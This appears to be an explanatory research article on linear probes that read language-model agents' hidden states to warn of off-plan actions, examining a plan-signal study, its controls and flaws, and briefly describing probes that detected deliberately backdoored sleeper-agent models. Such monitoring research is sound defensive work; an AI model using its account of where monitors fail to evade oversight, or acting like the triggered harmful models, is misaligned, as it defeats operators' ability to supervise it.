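# Linear probes as early warning of off-plan behaviour in language-model agents, and the controls that test them

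## Agents, hidden states and linear probes

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the program sends the model a text, the model produces an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next step. Agents often write a plan near the start of a task and later act against it. One proposal for warning the operator in advance is to look for signs of this inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long vectors of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a small statistical model fitted to these vectors to predict something from them. If a probe could detect that the plan was about to lose its influence on the computation, it could raise an alarm some steps before the agent did anything off-plan.

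The study closest to this proposal is Mehta and Datta's *Plans Fade Fast* (2026). They ran Meta's open-weight Llama models through household chores in a text game and measured how much an early plan still changed the hidden states a few steps later.

### One run of an agent

Their agents follow a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and responds with an action aₜ. It chooses the action on the basis of the context

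cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which is simply everything that has happened so far. ReAct (the name joins reasoning and acting) also lets the model produce thoughts. A thought is free text. It changes nothing in the environment and brings no observation back, but it joins the context, so every later action can depend on it. A written plan is a thought in this sense.

The environment is ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The six task types are placing one object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. The agent receives a list of the furniture in the room at the start, and after that it sees only the result of its last command and what is at its current location. A failed command returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. *Test-Time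 Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which uses the same environment, gives its agent ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look.

Yao and colleagues print a complete run of the task "put a clean knife in countertop". The opening observation lists 25 places, among them six cabinets, three drawers and three countertops. In its first thought, the agent plans to find and take a knife, clean it at the sink basin and put it on a countertop. In another thought, it lists where a knife might be and plans to check the places one by one, starting with cabinet 1. It goes to all six cabinets, the three drawers and countertop 1 before it finds a knife at countertop 2. It takes the knife, writes a thought that the sink comes next, goes there and cleans the knife. It then writes that the countertop comes next, returns to countertop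 1 and puts the knife down. The run takes sixteen actions and five thoughts.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the history again at every step. By the sixteenth action, the plan is one sentence near the top of a long text. But later thoughts, such as "Next, I need to go to sinkbasin", restate parts of the plan, so a late action could follow it without drawing on the original sentence.

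Whether an action is off-plan depends on the criterion used. One agent planned to check the places one by one, but it found three cabinets and all the drawers closed and moved on without opening any of them. Only a strict reader would count that as off-plan, and the run succeeded anyway. A run can also fail with little departure from the plan. In another run of the same game, with a prompt whose thoughts only restated the current subgoal, the agent planned to find a clean knife and put it on the countertop. It took an unwashed knife, put it down and then repeated the same command over and over without effect. It failed much more because the plan was bad than because it departed from the plan. As their criterion, Mehta and Datta had a second language model score the agent's agreement with its plan from 0 to 1, and they counted the first score below 0.5 as the deviation.

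Before the second action call, their program also inserts a message asking the model for a step-by-step plan, with every physical action in order and with specific objects and locations. The request and the model's reply, together called the *plan exchange*, stay in the history for the rest of the task.

### Hidden states and where to read them

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the vector is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed. This running sum is the *residual stream*, an idea that the Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Notes on that paper, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*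 (2026), give the update as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σ h(xᵢ), then xᵢ₊₂ = xᵢ₊₁ + m(xᵢ₊₁).

The terms h are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m is a small network that works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the residual stream, what an early layer contributes can remain there for a later layer to use. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that the models store features in small subspaces of the stream, and that later layers read them from there. This gives some reason to expect that a simple weighted sum over the vector could detect them too.

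Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 80,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and the researcher has to choose which to probe. Mehta and Datta chose layer 32 for their probe and read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its response.

The monitor reads the state at the last token of the prompt because only that token's vector can draw on the whole history, including the newest observation. In a model of this family, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The model also computes the start of its next output from the last token. Since the action does not exist yet, a monitor that reads the state there could in principle step in before the agent acts. The chat format ends every prompt with the same marker, which opens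 the assistant's turn, so differences in the state between steps come from the context and not from the token itself.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many places in a model without changing it. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

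To predict a quantity, such as how strongly the plan still affects the computation, the probe takes a hidden state h and returns

ŷ = w · h + b,

that is, it multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. To predict a yes or no, such as whether the next action will be off-plan, it squeezes the same sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

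A probe with more than two classes has one set of weights per class. Alain and Bengio use the form softmax(Wh + b), which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that give the best predictions on known examples. Mehta and Datta's main probe is a Ridge regression, which minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, α‖w‖², that discourages large weights.

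A more powerful predictor would often score higher than a linear probe, but a linear probe tests whether the hidden state holds the information in a usable form, one that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the photograph, but nobody could recognise the lion from them in time to run away. A good score does not show whether the model uses the information.

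### Training, testing and two scores

A probe with 8,192 weights has about six weights for every example in Mehta and Datta's main data set, which holds 1,360 states from 80 tasks. With that many weights, an unpenalised probe could reproduce any labels on the examples used to fit it. Alain and Bengio warn that such overfitting makes the measurement meaningless. Researchers therefore fit the probe on one part of the data (the training data) and score it on another (the test data).

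*Cross-validation* repeats this so that every task is used for both training and testing. With 80 tasks, the researcher makes five groups, or folds, of 16, fits the probe on the 64 tasks in four of the folds and scores it on the fifth. This is repeated until each fold has been the test set once, and the five scores are averaged. All the steps of a task go into the same fold, because otherwise the probe might do well on the ninth step of the knife task merely because it was trained on the eighth.

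The usual measure for yes-or-no predictions is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the probe scores three states just before off-plan actions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two states from stretches without off-plan actions 0.6 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, missing only the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold for an alarm has to be chosen separately.

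For quantities the usual score is *R²*, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values. Take true values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3. Their squared distances from that average add up to 0.14. If the probe predicts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, its squared errors add up to 0.02, and R² is 1 − 0.02/0.14, about 0.86. A predictor that always returned the average would get 0, and a worse one would get a negative number.

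### Forecasting behaviour from hidden states

Using a probe to predict what a model will do, rather than what its input contains, is a more recent idea. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested whether a linear probe could predict the answer Llama-3.1-8B would give. The probe used the hidden state at layer 18 of 32, taken at the final token of the prompt, before the model wrote an explanation and then its answer.

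When the probe's confidence fell below a threshold, it made no prediction and the model carried on writing. The threshold, set on separate data, was the lowest confidence at which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. Over 27 text-classification data sets, this cut computation by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. The same method also predicted whether the model would decline to answer, break a required output format, or respond with low confidence. The probe was confident enough to make a prediction in 83% of cases for refusals of malicious requests, but typically in only around 4% for low-confidence answers.

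They also tried probing earlier tokens. On one data set, probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and performance rose sharply towards the final tokens, which supports probing the last token.

Their limits matter more for agents than their successes do. Probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer. The correlation between output length and the probe's accuracy was −6.1%, against −0.41% for input length. The effect is small, but it suggests that forecasting a run of dozens of steps would be harder. Attempts to predict whether an answer would be *incorrect* were close to random. Agents are also harder to forecast than single answers because what an agent does at step ten depends on observations that its hidden state at step five cannot contain, such as the contents of a drawer it has yet to open.

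Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports a much higher score in a more unusual setting. Its researchers had deliberately trained models to turn harmful when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. They built a probe from just two lines of text, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, and used the difference between the hidden states for the two answers as the probe's weights. The probe picked out the prompts that would trigger the harmful behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3%. They suspect that the training that planted the trigger may have made the signal so easy to find.

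### The early-warning argument

Applied to an agent's plan, the idea becomes an argument with five premises.

1. *A plan in the history leaves a measurable trace in later hidden states.* Mehta and Datta look for it by replay pairing: they run the same recorded actions and observations through the model with and without the plan exchange and compare the hidden states. The distance between the two states is the *plan signal*.

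2. *A linear probe can predict that trace from an ordinary run.* Replay needs a second pass through the model, with an edited history, at every step. A monitor would have only the one run in front of it.

3. *The probe reads more than position in the run or the identity of the task.* If the trace shrank by the same amount at every step of every run, a step counter would predict it just as well. If it were weak throughout in certain tasks, recognising the task would be enough.

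4. *The trace fades before off-plan actions, and does not fade equally in runs that stay on plan.* The first half gives the alarm its lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the first off-plan action. The second half keeps the alarm from going off in every run.

5. *Acting on the warning improves the outcome.* The operator might remind the agent of its plan, ask for a new one, or stop the run and call a person, and the run has to end better for it than it would have ended without the alarm.

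## What the plan signal measures

The premise of the early-warning argument is that a written plan leaves a measurable trace in later hidden states. An ordinary run does not show whether this is true. If the agent carries a knife to the sink, it may be following its plan, but the task description and the knife in its hand might have been enough to lead it there. Mehta and Datta therefore compare each hidden state with the one the same model computes at the same point of the same run without the plan in its history.

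### Replay pairing

The agent first runs normally (condition A), with the plan exchange in its history from the second action call on. At every action call, the program saves h_A, the hidden state at the last prompt token. It does not save a hidden state at the extra call in which the model writes the plan.

For condition B, the program builds a second history for each of those action calls. It copies everything from A word for word, including the agent's thoughts, except the two messages of the plan exchange. It sends this history to the model, saves the hidden state, h_B, and discards the model's answer. The next history in B continues with what the agent did in A, so both conditions contain the same actions. If the agent without a plan could act freely, it might go to the fridge while the agent with a plan went to the sink, and the hidden states would differ because the agents were in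 different places.

The plan signal at a given step and layer is

1 − cos(h_A, h_B) = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖),

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. Take h_A = (3, 4) and h_B = (4, 3). Their product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the signal is 0.04. If h_B is (4, −3) instead, the product is 0 and the signal is 1. If h_B is (6, 8), which points the same way as h_A but is twice as long, the signal is 0, because the cosine ignores length. The largest possible value is 2, for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

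Before the plan request, the two histories are identical, so the signal there should be zero. Mehta and Datta measured less than 10⁻⁸. This confirms that the program rebuilds the history correctly and that the model computes the same state from it both times. It does not explain why the states differ later, when only one history contains the plan exchange.

### How large the signal is and how fast it falls

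With Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks, Mehta and Datta measured an average signal of 0.453 at the first action after the plan exchange. One action later, it had fallen by a factor of 4.1 to 0.110. These values correspond to angles between vectors of about 57 and 27 degrees. The first version of the study also gives 0.060 and 0.027 for later steps, so most of the fall happens within a single action and the rest is slower.

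These figures are averages over 15 layers. Mehta and Datta sampled every fourth layer between 24 and 56 and every eighth layer elsewhere, so the average gives more weight to the middle of the model, where the signal is largest. At the first action, the signal peaks at 0.686 at layer 32, so they chose that layer for their probe. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results on 20 tasks. Its signal fell from 0.382 to 0.068, a factor of 5.6, and peaked at layer 12 of 32, about the same relative depth as layer 32 in the larger model.

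The fall was similar across tasks. In all six ALFWorld task types, the signal started between 0.445 and 0.474 and fell by a factor of 4.0 to 4.4. Plans with three or four actions also showed a similar pattern to plans with six to eight. This consistency makes the finding more robust within ALFWorld, but it is less encouraging for monitoring, which requires a signal that behaves differently in runs that are about to go wrong. The averages could still hide such differences between individual runs.

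A known weakness of cosine similarity is that a few "rogue" dimensions with unusually large values can dominate it. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this in every transformer model it tested. In two layers of XLNet, one of those models, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. The vectors used above, (3, 4) and (4, −3), show the effect. The signal between them is 1, but adding a third number, 50, to both lowers it to about 0.01, although the first two numbers differ as much as before. The problem persists in newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites work on large language models in which single dimensions reach values in the thousands.

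Mehta and Datta's formula does not correct for the distortion from oversized dimensions. This distortion probably doesn't explain the signal's fall from the first action to the second, since any oversized dimensions at a given layer are likely to be present for both. The differences between layers are more doubtful, because Timkey and van Schijndel found the distortion to be worst in the final layers. A low signal there could partly come from the measure itself.

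### Sensitivity, content and following

A large plan signal means that the hidden state is sensitive to whether the plan exchange is in the history. It does not show that the state represents the plan's content, such as "first the sink, then the countertop", or that the agent will follow the plan. A request to describe the weather, with the model's reply, would also change the next hidden state, even though it contains no plan. Conversely, if the agent's thoughts repeat the plan, the state may represent its content equally well with or without the exchange, and the signal will then be close to zero.

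Other researchers have looked for content directly by trying to decode what a model is about to write or do. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used rhyming couplets, where if the first line ends in "fright", the second must end in something like "night". They trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict that last word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appears. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probe did much better at the line break than at the tokens right after it. As a control, they trained probes to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. So the state at the line break seems to hold specific information about a later word.

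They then tested whether the models used this information, with activation patching. They ran the model on a line ending in "dread", saved the hidden state at one token and layer, and substituted it for the corresponding state in a run where the line ended in "doom". If the model then completed the couplet with a rhyme for "dread", the inserted state must have influenced its choice. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in the plan study, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the rhyme word at the end of the first line changed the rhyme at a peak rate of 86%.

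Llama therefore seems to draw on the original word when producing the rhyme, and to make little use of the information the probe finds at the line break. The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and a rhyme is much smaller than a household plan. But the result is a clear case, in the same model, of information that a probe can decode and the model hardly uses. It also suggests that Llama might treat a written plan in the same way, retrieving it from the history when needed and carrying little of it in the latest state. If so, the plan signal could be low while the plan was still guiding the model's actions.

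Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a setting closer to an agent's. The open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time towards a goal, on fully visible grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The researchers read the model's hidden states at three tokens just before it began to reason about its move and at three tokens just after it finished.

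To recover the agent's plan, they trained a small Transformer network to predict its next ten moves from these states. The network predicted all ten moves at once so that it couldn't base later moves on its own earlier guesses, which would have made a good score weaker evidence about the agent. The best version predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases from the states before reasoning and in 66.5% from the states after it. For longer sequences, the states before reasoning gave better predictions. From those states, the network got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among four directions.

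Random guessing is a low bar, though, because routes to a goal are not random. If the goal is at the bottom right, the agent will mostly move down and right, so a network given only the goal's direction would easily beat chance. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the agent's future behaviour rather than a written plan, since the agent had not written one. As with Llama's rhymes, they could not show that the model used the information where they read it, because patching a single layer at those tokens did not change the agent's moves.

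In the same study, a small neural network correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of the squares in 11 × 11 grids from hidden states, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. A linear monitor may therefore miss much of what a hidden state holds about the task.

The plan signal also depends on which part of the model one reads. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B write programs with several subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output revealed the next subtask. They fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked it what operation was being performed. With output taken three tokens before the subtask's code began, the model's description matched the subtask in more than 90% of cases. The method did not work when they fed in the full residual-stream state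 instead. The content of a plan may thus occupy a small part of the stream, and a cosine taken over all 8,192 numbers could largely miss it.

Researchers can study whether an agent follows its plan by examining its actions, without looking inside the model. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act with the plan in their context. A run passed their rule-based check only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the plan's order, with other actions allowed in between. On ALFWorld, 21.5% to 27.4% of runs passed, depending on the model. Between 36% and 50% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, but almost none did when it had eight or more.

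The plan signal, by contrast, fell in much the same way for short and long plans. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose. But if the signal tracked whether agents follow their plans, we would expect it to fall further or faster for long plans.

An agent can also follow its plan without depending on it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of its plan. Without an explicit plan, the agent fell back on workflows learned in training. When a written plan matches one of these workflows, removing the plan from the history may change very little. The agent would then show a low plan signal even though it followed the plan perfectly.

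### What else differs between the two histories

Even if the signal measures sensitivity, it doesn't show what the model is sensitive to. Leaving out the plan exchange shortens the history and moves the last token to an earlier position, and position affects a language model's computations. It also changes the shape of the conversation. In condition A, the agent has just answered an interrupting request with a list, while in condition B it goes straight from an observation to its next action. Leaving out an exchange of the same length about the plot of a novel would produce all of these differences.

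The steep fall after the first action fits this explanation about as well as it fits a fading plan. At the first action, the plan exchange is the newest addition to one history and absent from the other. One action later, both histories end in the same thought, action and observation. Mehta and Datta attribute the fall partly to this growing stretch of shared text, which dilutes the effect of any single earlier exchange, and partly to the agent repeating the plan in its thoughts. The dilution would occur whether or not the earlier exchange contained a plan.

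They list the controls that could separate these possibilities, but they have not run them:

- *Length-matched filler.* The plan exchange gives way to an equally long exchange about something else. If the filler moved the hidden state as far as the plan does, the plan's content would explain little of the signal.
- *A shuffled plan.* The text keeps its length and most of its wording but no longer makes sense as a plan. A clear difference from the real plan would be evidence that the model responds to the plan as a plan.
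- *A paraphrase.* The content stays and the wording changes. If the hidden state barely moved, it would depend on what the plan means more than on how the model phrased it.
- *Plan ablations.* Parts of the plan disappear, for instance the step of heating the tomato. This would show which parts the state depends on.

The effect of the plan's content could be larger than the measured signal of 0.453, so that figure is not an upper limit. The effects are shifts in a vector, and a shift due to position could cancel part of the shift due to content.

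### Plan text that returns through the agent's thoughts

From the second action on, condition B can contain information about the plan, because the program copies in thoughts that the agent wrote with the plan in view. If the agent wrote "Next I need to clean the knife, as planned", that sentence appears in both histories. The more often an agent restates its plan, the more alike the two histories become and the lower the signal gets. A monitor could therefore record the same low signal for an agent that keeps restating its plan as for one that has lost track of it.

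An extreme form of this problem spoiled part of the original data. Mehta and Datta had also run their agent on HotpotQA, where it answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Their first version reported that the signal fell by a factor of 12.4 on HotpotQA, three times as much as in ALFWorld. They suggested that Wikipedia passages overwrite the plan faster because they have little to do with it, whereas ALFWorld observations mention the objects the plan is about. They later found that their program had collected the plan and the first action in a single reply, then copied the whole reply into condition B. At the second action, the history that was supposed to omit the plan therefore contained it, which could by itself account for much of the fall. Many runs had also dropped out, leaving 49 at the first action and 25 at the second. The revised version excludes the HotpotQA data from its evidence.

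Reasoning models make the problem worse, because they write out long passages of reasoning before each action. The study included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With ordinary replay, its signal averaged 0.022 on five tasks, while Llama's was about 4.5 times as high. These figures are probably for the second action after the plan, since they put Llama at about 0.10, close to its average there. In the first version, Mehta and Datta argued that the reasoning repeated the plan and so carried it into condition B. When they deleted every reasoning block from B's history to correct for this, the signal rose to 0.058, which they reported as a 163% recovery. It rose in all five tasks, and five further tasks gave a similar increase.

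But condition A still had its reasoning blocks. The two histories now differed in both the plan exchange and all of the earlier reasoning, and either could have made the hidden states differ. The pre-plan check shows that the missing reasoning did have an effect. The signal should be zero before the plan exists, but with the blocks deleted from B alone, it was already 0.0199 at layer 32. That is more than half the size of the 0.036 rise that the first version called a recovery. Subtracting 0.0199 may not correct for this, because the effect may grow as the agent writes more reasoning and the program deletes more of it.

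The first version included a check for such an effect, but the check could not have detected it. It applied the same deletion to the ordinary Llama model, which writes no reasoning blocks, so there was nothing to delete. The small rise in that model's signal, 4.8%, therefore did not show that deleting text does no harm, as it had seemed to.

The program can fix this by deleting the reasoning from A as well. The two histories are then identical again before the plan, and neither has a reasoning block that the other lacks. Mehta and Datta had five pairs of runs that looked as if they had been edited this way. The pre-plan difference was zero, and the signal at the second action was 0.0309 at layer 32. But they had not kept the program that produced these runs or its random seed, and the ordinary runs available for comparison were separate runs with their own random variation. The revised version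 therefore gives no recovery figure and presents 0.0309 only as a description of those five pairs. Even the matched deletion is crude, because it removes all of the reasoning, not just the parts that repeat the plan. Cutting only those parts, or replacing the blocks with filler of the same length, would be a better test.

In Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, the signal rose during the run. With reasoning switched on, it went from 0.030 early in the run to about 0.13 some 17 steps later. This result comes from 270 pairs of states across 15 tasks, and the runs were longer than Llama's, so it is not a controlled comparison. The same controls are also missing here, so the rise doesn't establish that Qwen3 relies on its plan more and more. Still, the result shows that the signal does not fall in every agent with a plan. An alarm triggered by a low signal would need a different design for a model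 like Qwen3.

### Fading and persistence

In the first version of the study, *Plans Don't Persist* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta wrote that the plan exists only in the context, with "no internal backup", and concluded that agents keep no usable plan once its text is gone. The revised version, *Plans Fade Fast*, makes no such claim. It renames the plan signal the "plan-exchange contrast" and states that a small contrast does not mean the model has erased the plan. It also corrects a comparison between the two models. The first version reported that the signal fell by a factor of 10.9 in the 8B model and 4.1 in the 70B model, but it measured the 8B fall from the first action to a later, lower value and the 70B fall from the first action to the second. Between the first two actions, the signal in the 8B model falls by a factor of 5.6.

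The measurements could not have supported the stronger claim. In condition A the plan stays in the history, so the model can draw on it at any step. A low signal at the fifth action means the plan's presence makes little difference to one hidden state at that moment, perhaps because the latest observation already makes the next action obvious. In condition B the plan exchange was never in the history, so B does not show what happens when a model sees a plan and then loses it. A separate experiment in the study shortens the agent's history, but this removes recent observations and actions as well as the plan.

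Persistence may also be the wrong thing to look for, for a more basic reason. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that a transformer can pass information to a later token only through attention, and that each transfer uses up a layer. A state formed in the upper layers therefore has few layers left in which to influence later tokens. They propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the task description and the progress visible in the text so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. In support of this, they changed what the relevant attention heads picked up from the task description while the model was halfway through a subtask, and the model switched to a different subtask. They studied short programs, and nobody has shown that an agent in a household game works the same way. If it does, a plan can guide the agent throughout the run without a lasting copy of it in the hidden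 states.

They also tracked the encoding of a subtask while the model was writing the code for it. This encoding stayed closer to its starting point than the encodings of other subtasks did, but it drifted away as the code neared completion, and the gap had narrowed by the end. They compare this to human intentions, which become less active once a person has carried them out. A monitor that raised a warning whenever an encoding faded might therefore also raise one when the agent had finished a step.

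## The probe and the shuffled-label control

An operator could use replay pairing while an agent is working, since the second history requires only what the agent has already done, but this would roughly double the computation. Mehta and Datta used about 36 GPU-hours for the paired runs on their 80 ALFWorld tasks. A probe would require far less computation, because it uses only the hidden state of condition A, which the model computes anyway.

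The second premise of the early-warning argument is that this shortcut works. That is not obvious, because the plan signal is the distance between two hidden states and the probe gets only one of them. The probe can succeed only if the state from the ordinary run varies in some regular way with its distance from the other state, which the model never computes in that run.

### Fitting the probe

The main probe uses 1,360 condition-A states from layer 32, 17 for each task. They start with the second action after the plan exchange, leaving out the first, where the signal is by far the largest. Mehta and Datta call the second action *probe offset* +1, the third +2, and so on.

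Each state hᵢ comes with a target yᵢ, the plan signal that replay pairing gave for the same step at the same layer. So the probe estimates the signal at the current step and does not forecast a later one. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖².

Mehta and Datta set α, the strength of the penalty on large weights, to 1.0.

An example with a single weight shows what the penalty does. Suppose the training set has two hidden states, the single numbers −1 and 1, with plan signals of 0.1 and 0.5. With b = 0.3 and w = 0.2, the probe reproduces both signals exactly. With α = 1, the best weight is 0.133, and the predictions move towards the average, to 0.167 and 0.433. The penalty makes the probe less accurate on the training states, with the aim of making it more accurate on new ones.

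For yes-or-no labels, Mehta and Datta used logistic regression, which minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ −log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of state i. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.303, so confident mistakes cost the most. The constant C, which they set to 1.0, weighs these errors against the size of the weights.

### The first version's scores

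In the first version of the study, the Ridge probe reached an R² of 0.875. A second probe separated states with a plan signal above 0.15 from those below it with an AUROC of 0.999. A third probe sorted states into four classes with an accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

The four classes are steps in the run, at probe offsets +1, +2, +3 and +5, with 80 states each. The probe correctly identified all 80 states at +1, 71 at +2, 59 at +3 and 66 at +5. Of its 44 mistakes, 43 confused neighbouring classes. One would expect this pattern from a probe that detects how far the run has got, so the result does not show that the hidden state contains anything about the plan.

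The AUROC of 0.999 may have a similar explanation. In a separate collection of five tasks, the signal at layer 32 averaged 0.184 at the second action after the plan exchange. If the signal then keeps falling, as the averages over all layers do, a threshold of 0.15 would mostly separate the second action from later ones. A probe could then score very well just by distinguishing the two.

Mehta and Datta's method of obtaining the scores also had two problems. The first version used *stratified* folds, which give each fold the same mix of labels but ignore which task a state comes from. With five such folds, when the probe is tested on one of a task's 17 states, about 13 of the other 16 are in the training data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of written reasoning, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) avoided this by keeping all the hidden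 states from one question in the same fold, because the states of one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

In the revised version, Mehta and Datta grouped the folds by task, and R² fell from 0.875 to 0.847. So tasks that appeared in both the training and test folds explain little of the original score.

The other problem is that Mehta and Datta used all 80 tasks to find the layer where the signal peaks, so every test task had influenced the choice of layer. It would be cleaner to choose the layer separately in each fold, using only the 64 training tasks. The revised version still uses the original layer and calls the probe result exploratory for that reason.

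This probably did little harm. The signal is high across a broad band of layers around 32, so using 64 tasks would most likely have led to the same layer or a nearby one. More importantly, Mehta and Datta chose the layer by the size of the signal, which is much better than trying the probe on all 15 layers and reporting the best score.

### Shuffling the labels

The shuffled-label control measures how well a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. The researcher leaves the states unchanged and randomly shuffles the labels among them, which keeps the numbers of positive and negative labels the same. The researcher then repeats the entire procedure, fitting a new probe in each fold and scoring it on the held-out states.

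The shuffled-label control is a permutation test. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. If that is true, the real labelling is equivalent to a random shuffle, and its score should be similar to the scores from shuffled labels.

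Take six states, three with each label. There are 20 ways to deal out the labels. If the real labelling gives a higher score than the other 19, the chance of this happening under the null hypothesis is 1/20. With over a thousand states, nobody can try every labelling, so researchers draw a random sample of m shuffles and compute

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m),

where k is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. A single shuffle can never give a p-value below 0.5. It takes 19 to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. Running many shuffles also shows where the chance scores are centred and how widely they vary, and neither is visible from one.

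The control does catch some serious mistakes, such as scoring a probe on the same states it was trained on. The probe could memorise the labels, so its AUROC would be close to 1.0 for shuffled labels too. The high score on the real labels would then be no evidence that the probe works.

### When labels are exchangeable

A permutation test is valid only if the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that every rearrangement of them is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Labels are often not exchangeable when the data come in groups.

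In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity from ten people looking at pictures of faces and ten others looking at pictures of houses. Each person contributed 30 recordings. A linear classifier could tell from a single recording whether the picture was a face or a house with 82.4% accuracy, which seems far above the 50% expected from guessing.

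But brain recordings also differ a lot between people, and each person had seen only one kind of picture. To measure this effect, Jamalabadi and colleagues assigned random labels by person, so that all of one person's recordings shared a label. The classifier still averaged 78.5% accuracy. Most of its apparent ability to tell faces from houses therefore came from differences between people. The score with the real labels was just high enough to remain significant. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would have broken up these groups and put chance near 50%, making the result look far stronger than it was.

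In their simulations, the inflation was greater with more dimensions and with fewer groups. A hidden state has 8,192 dimensions, so the warning applies to probes. In Mehta and Datta's yes-or-no data, the states can be grouped by task or by step. Recognising the step can help a probe predict the real labels, because all states at the same step have the same label. Recognising the task doesn't help, because every task has states with both labels.

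### A shuffled score of 0.297

Mehta and Datta ran the shuffled-label control on a probe that separates states at probe offset +1 from states at +3 and later. At layer 8, the AUROC was 1.000 with the real labels and 0.297 with shuffled ones. They report no shuffled score for layer 32 or for the Ridge regression, so the control does not cover their main probe.

The shuffled score is well below 0.5, which is strange because a probe with nothing to learn should rank a positive state above a negative one about half the time. Mehta and Datta attribute the low value to the variance of cross-validation on a small sample, and say the drop from 1.000 is what matters. The 0.703 drop they report overstates the case, since a drop to chance would be 0.5 and the rest comes from the shuffled probe scoring below chance.

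How much variance should we expect? For n₁ positive and n₂ negative states with unrelated scores, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)).

If Mehta and Datta used every available state, they had 80 at offset +1 and 1,200 at +3 or later. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the score of 0.297 about six standard deviations below 0.5. If they used 80 states of each kind, as in the four-class probe, the standard deviation is 0.046 and the score is still more than four standard deviations below 0.5. With only 16 of each, it would be about two standard deviations below, which is unusual but not implausible.

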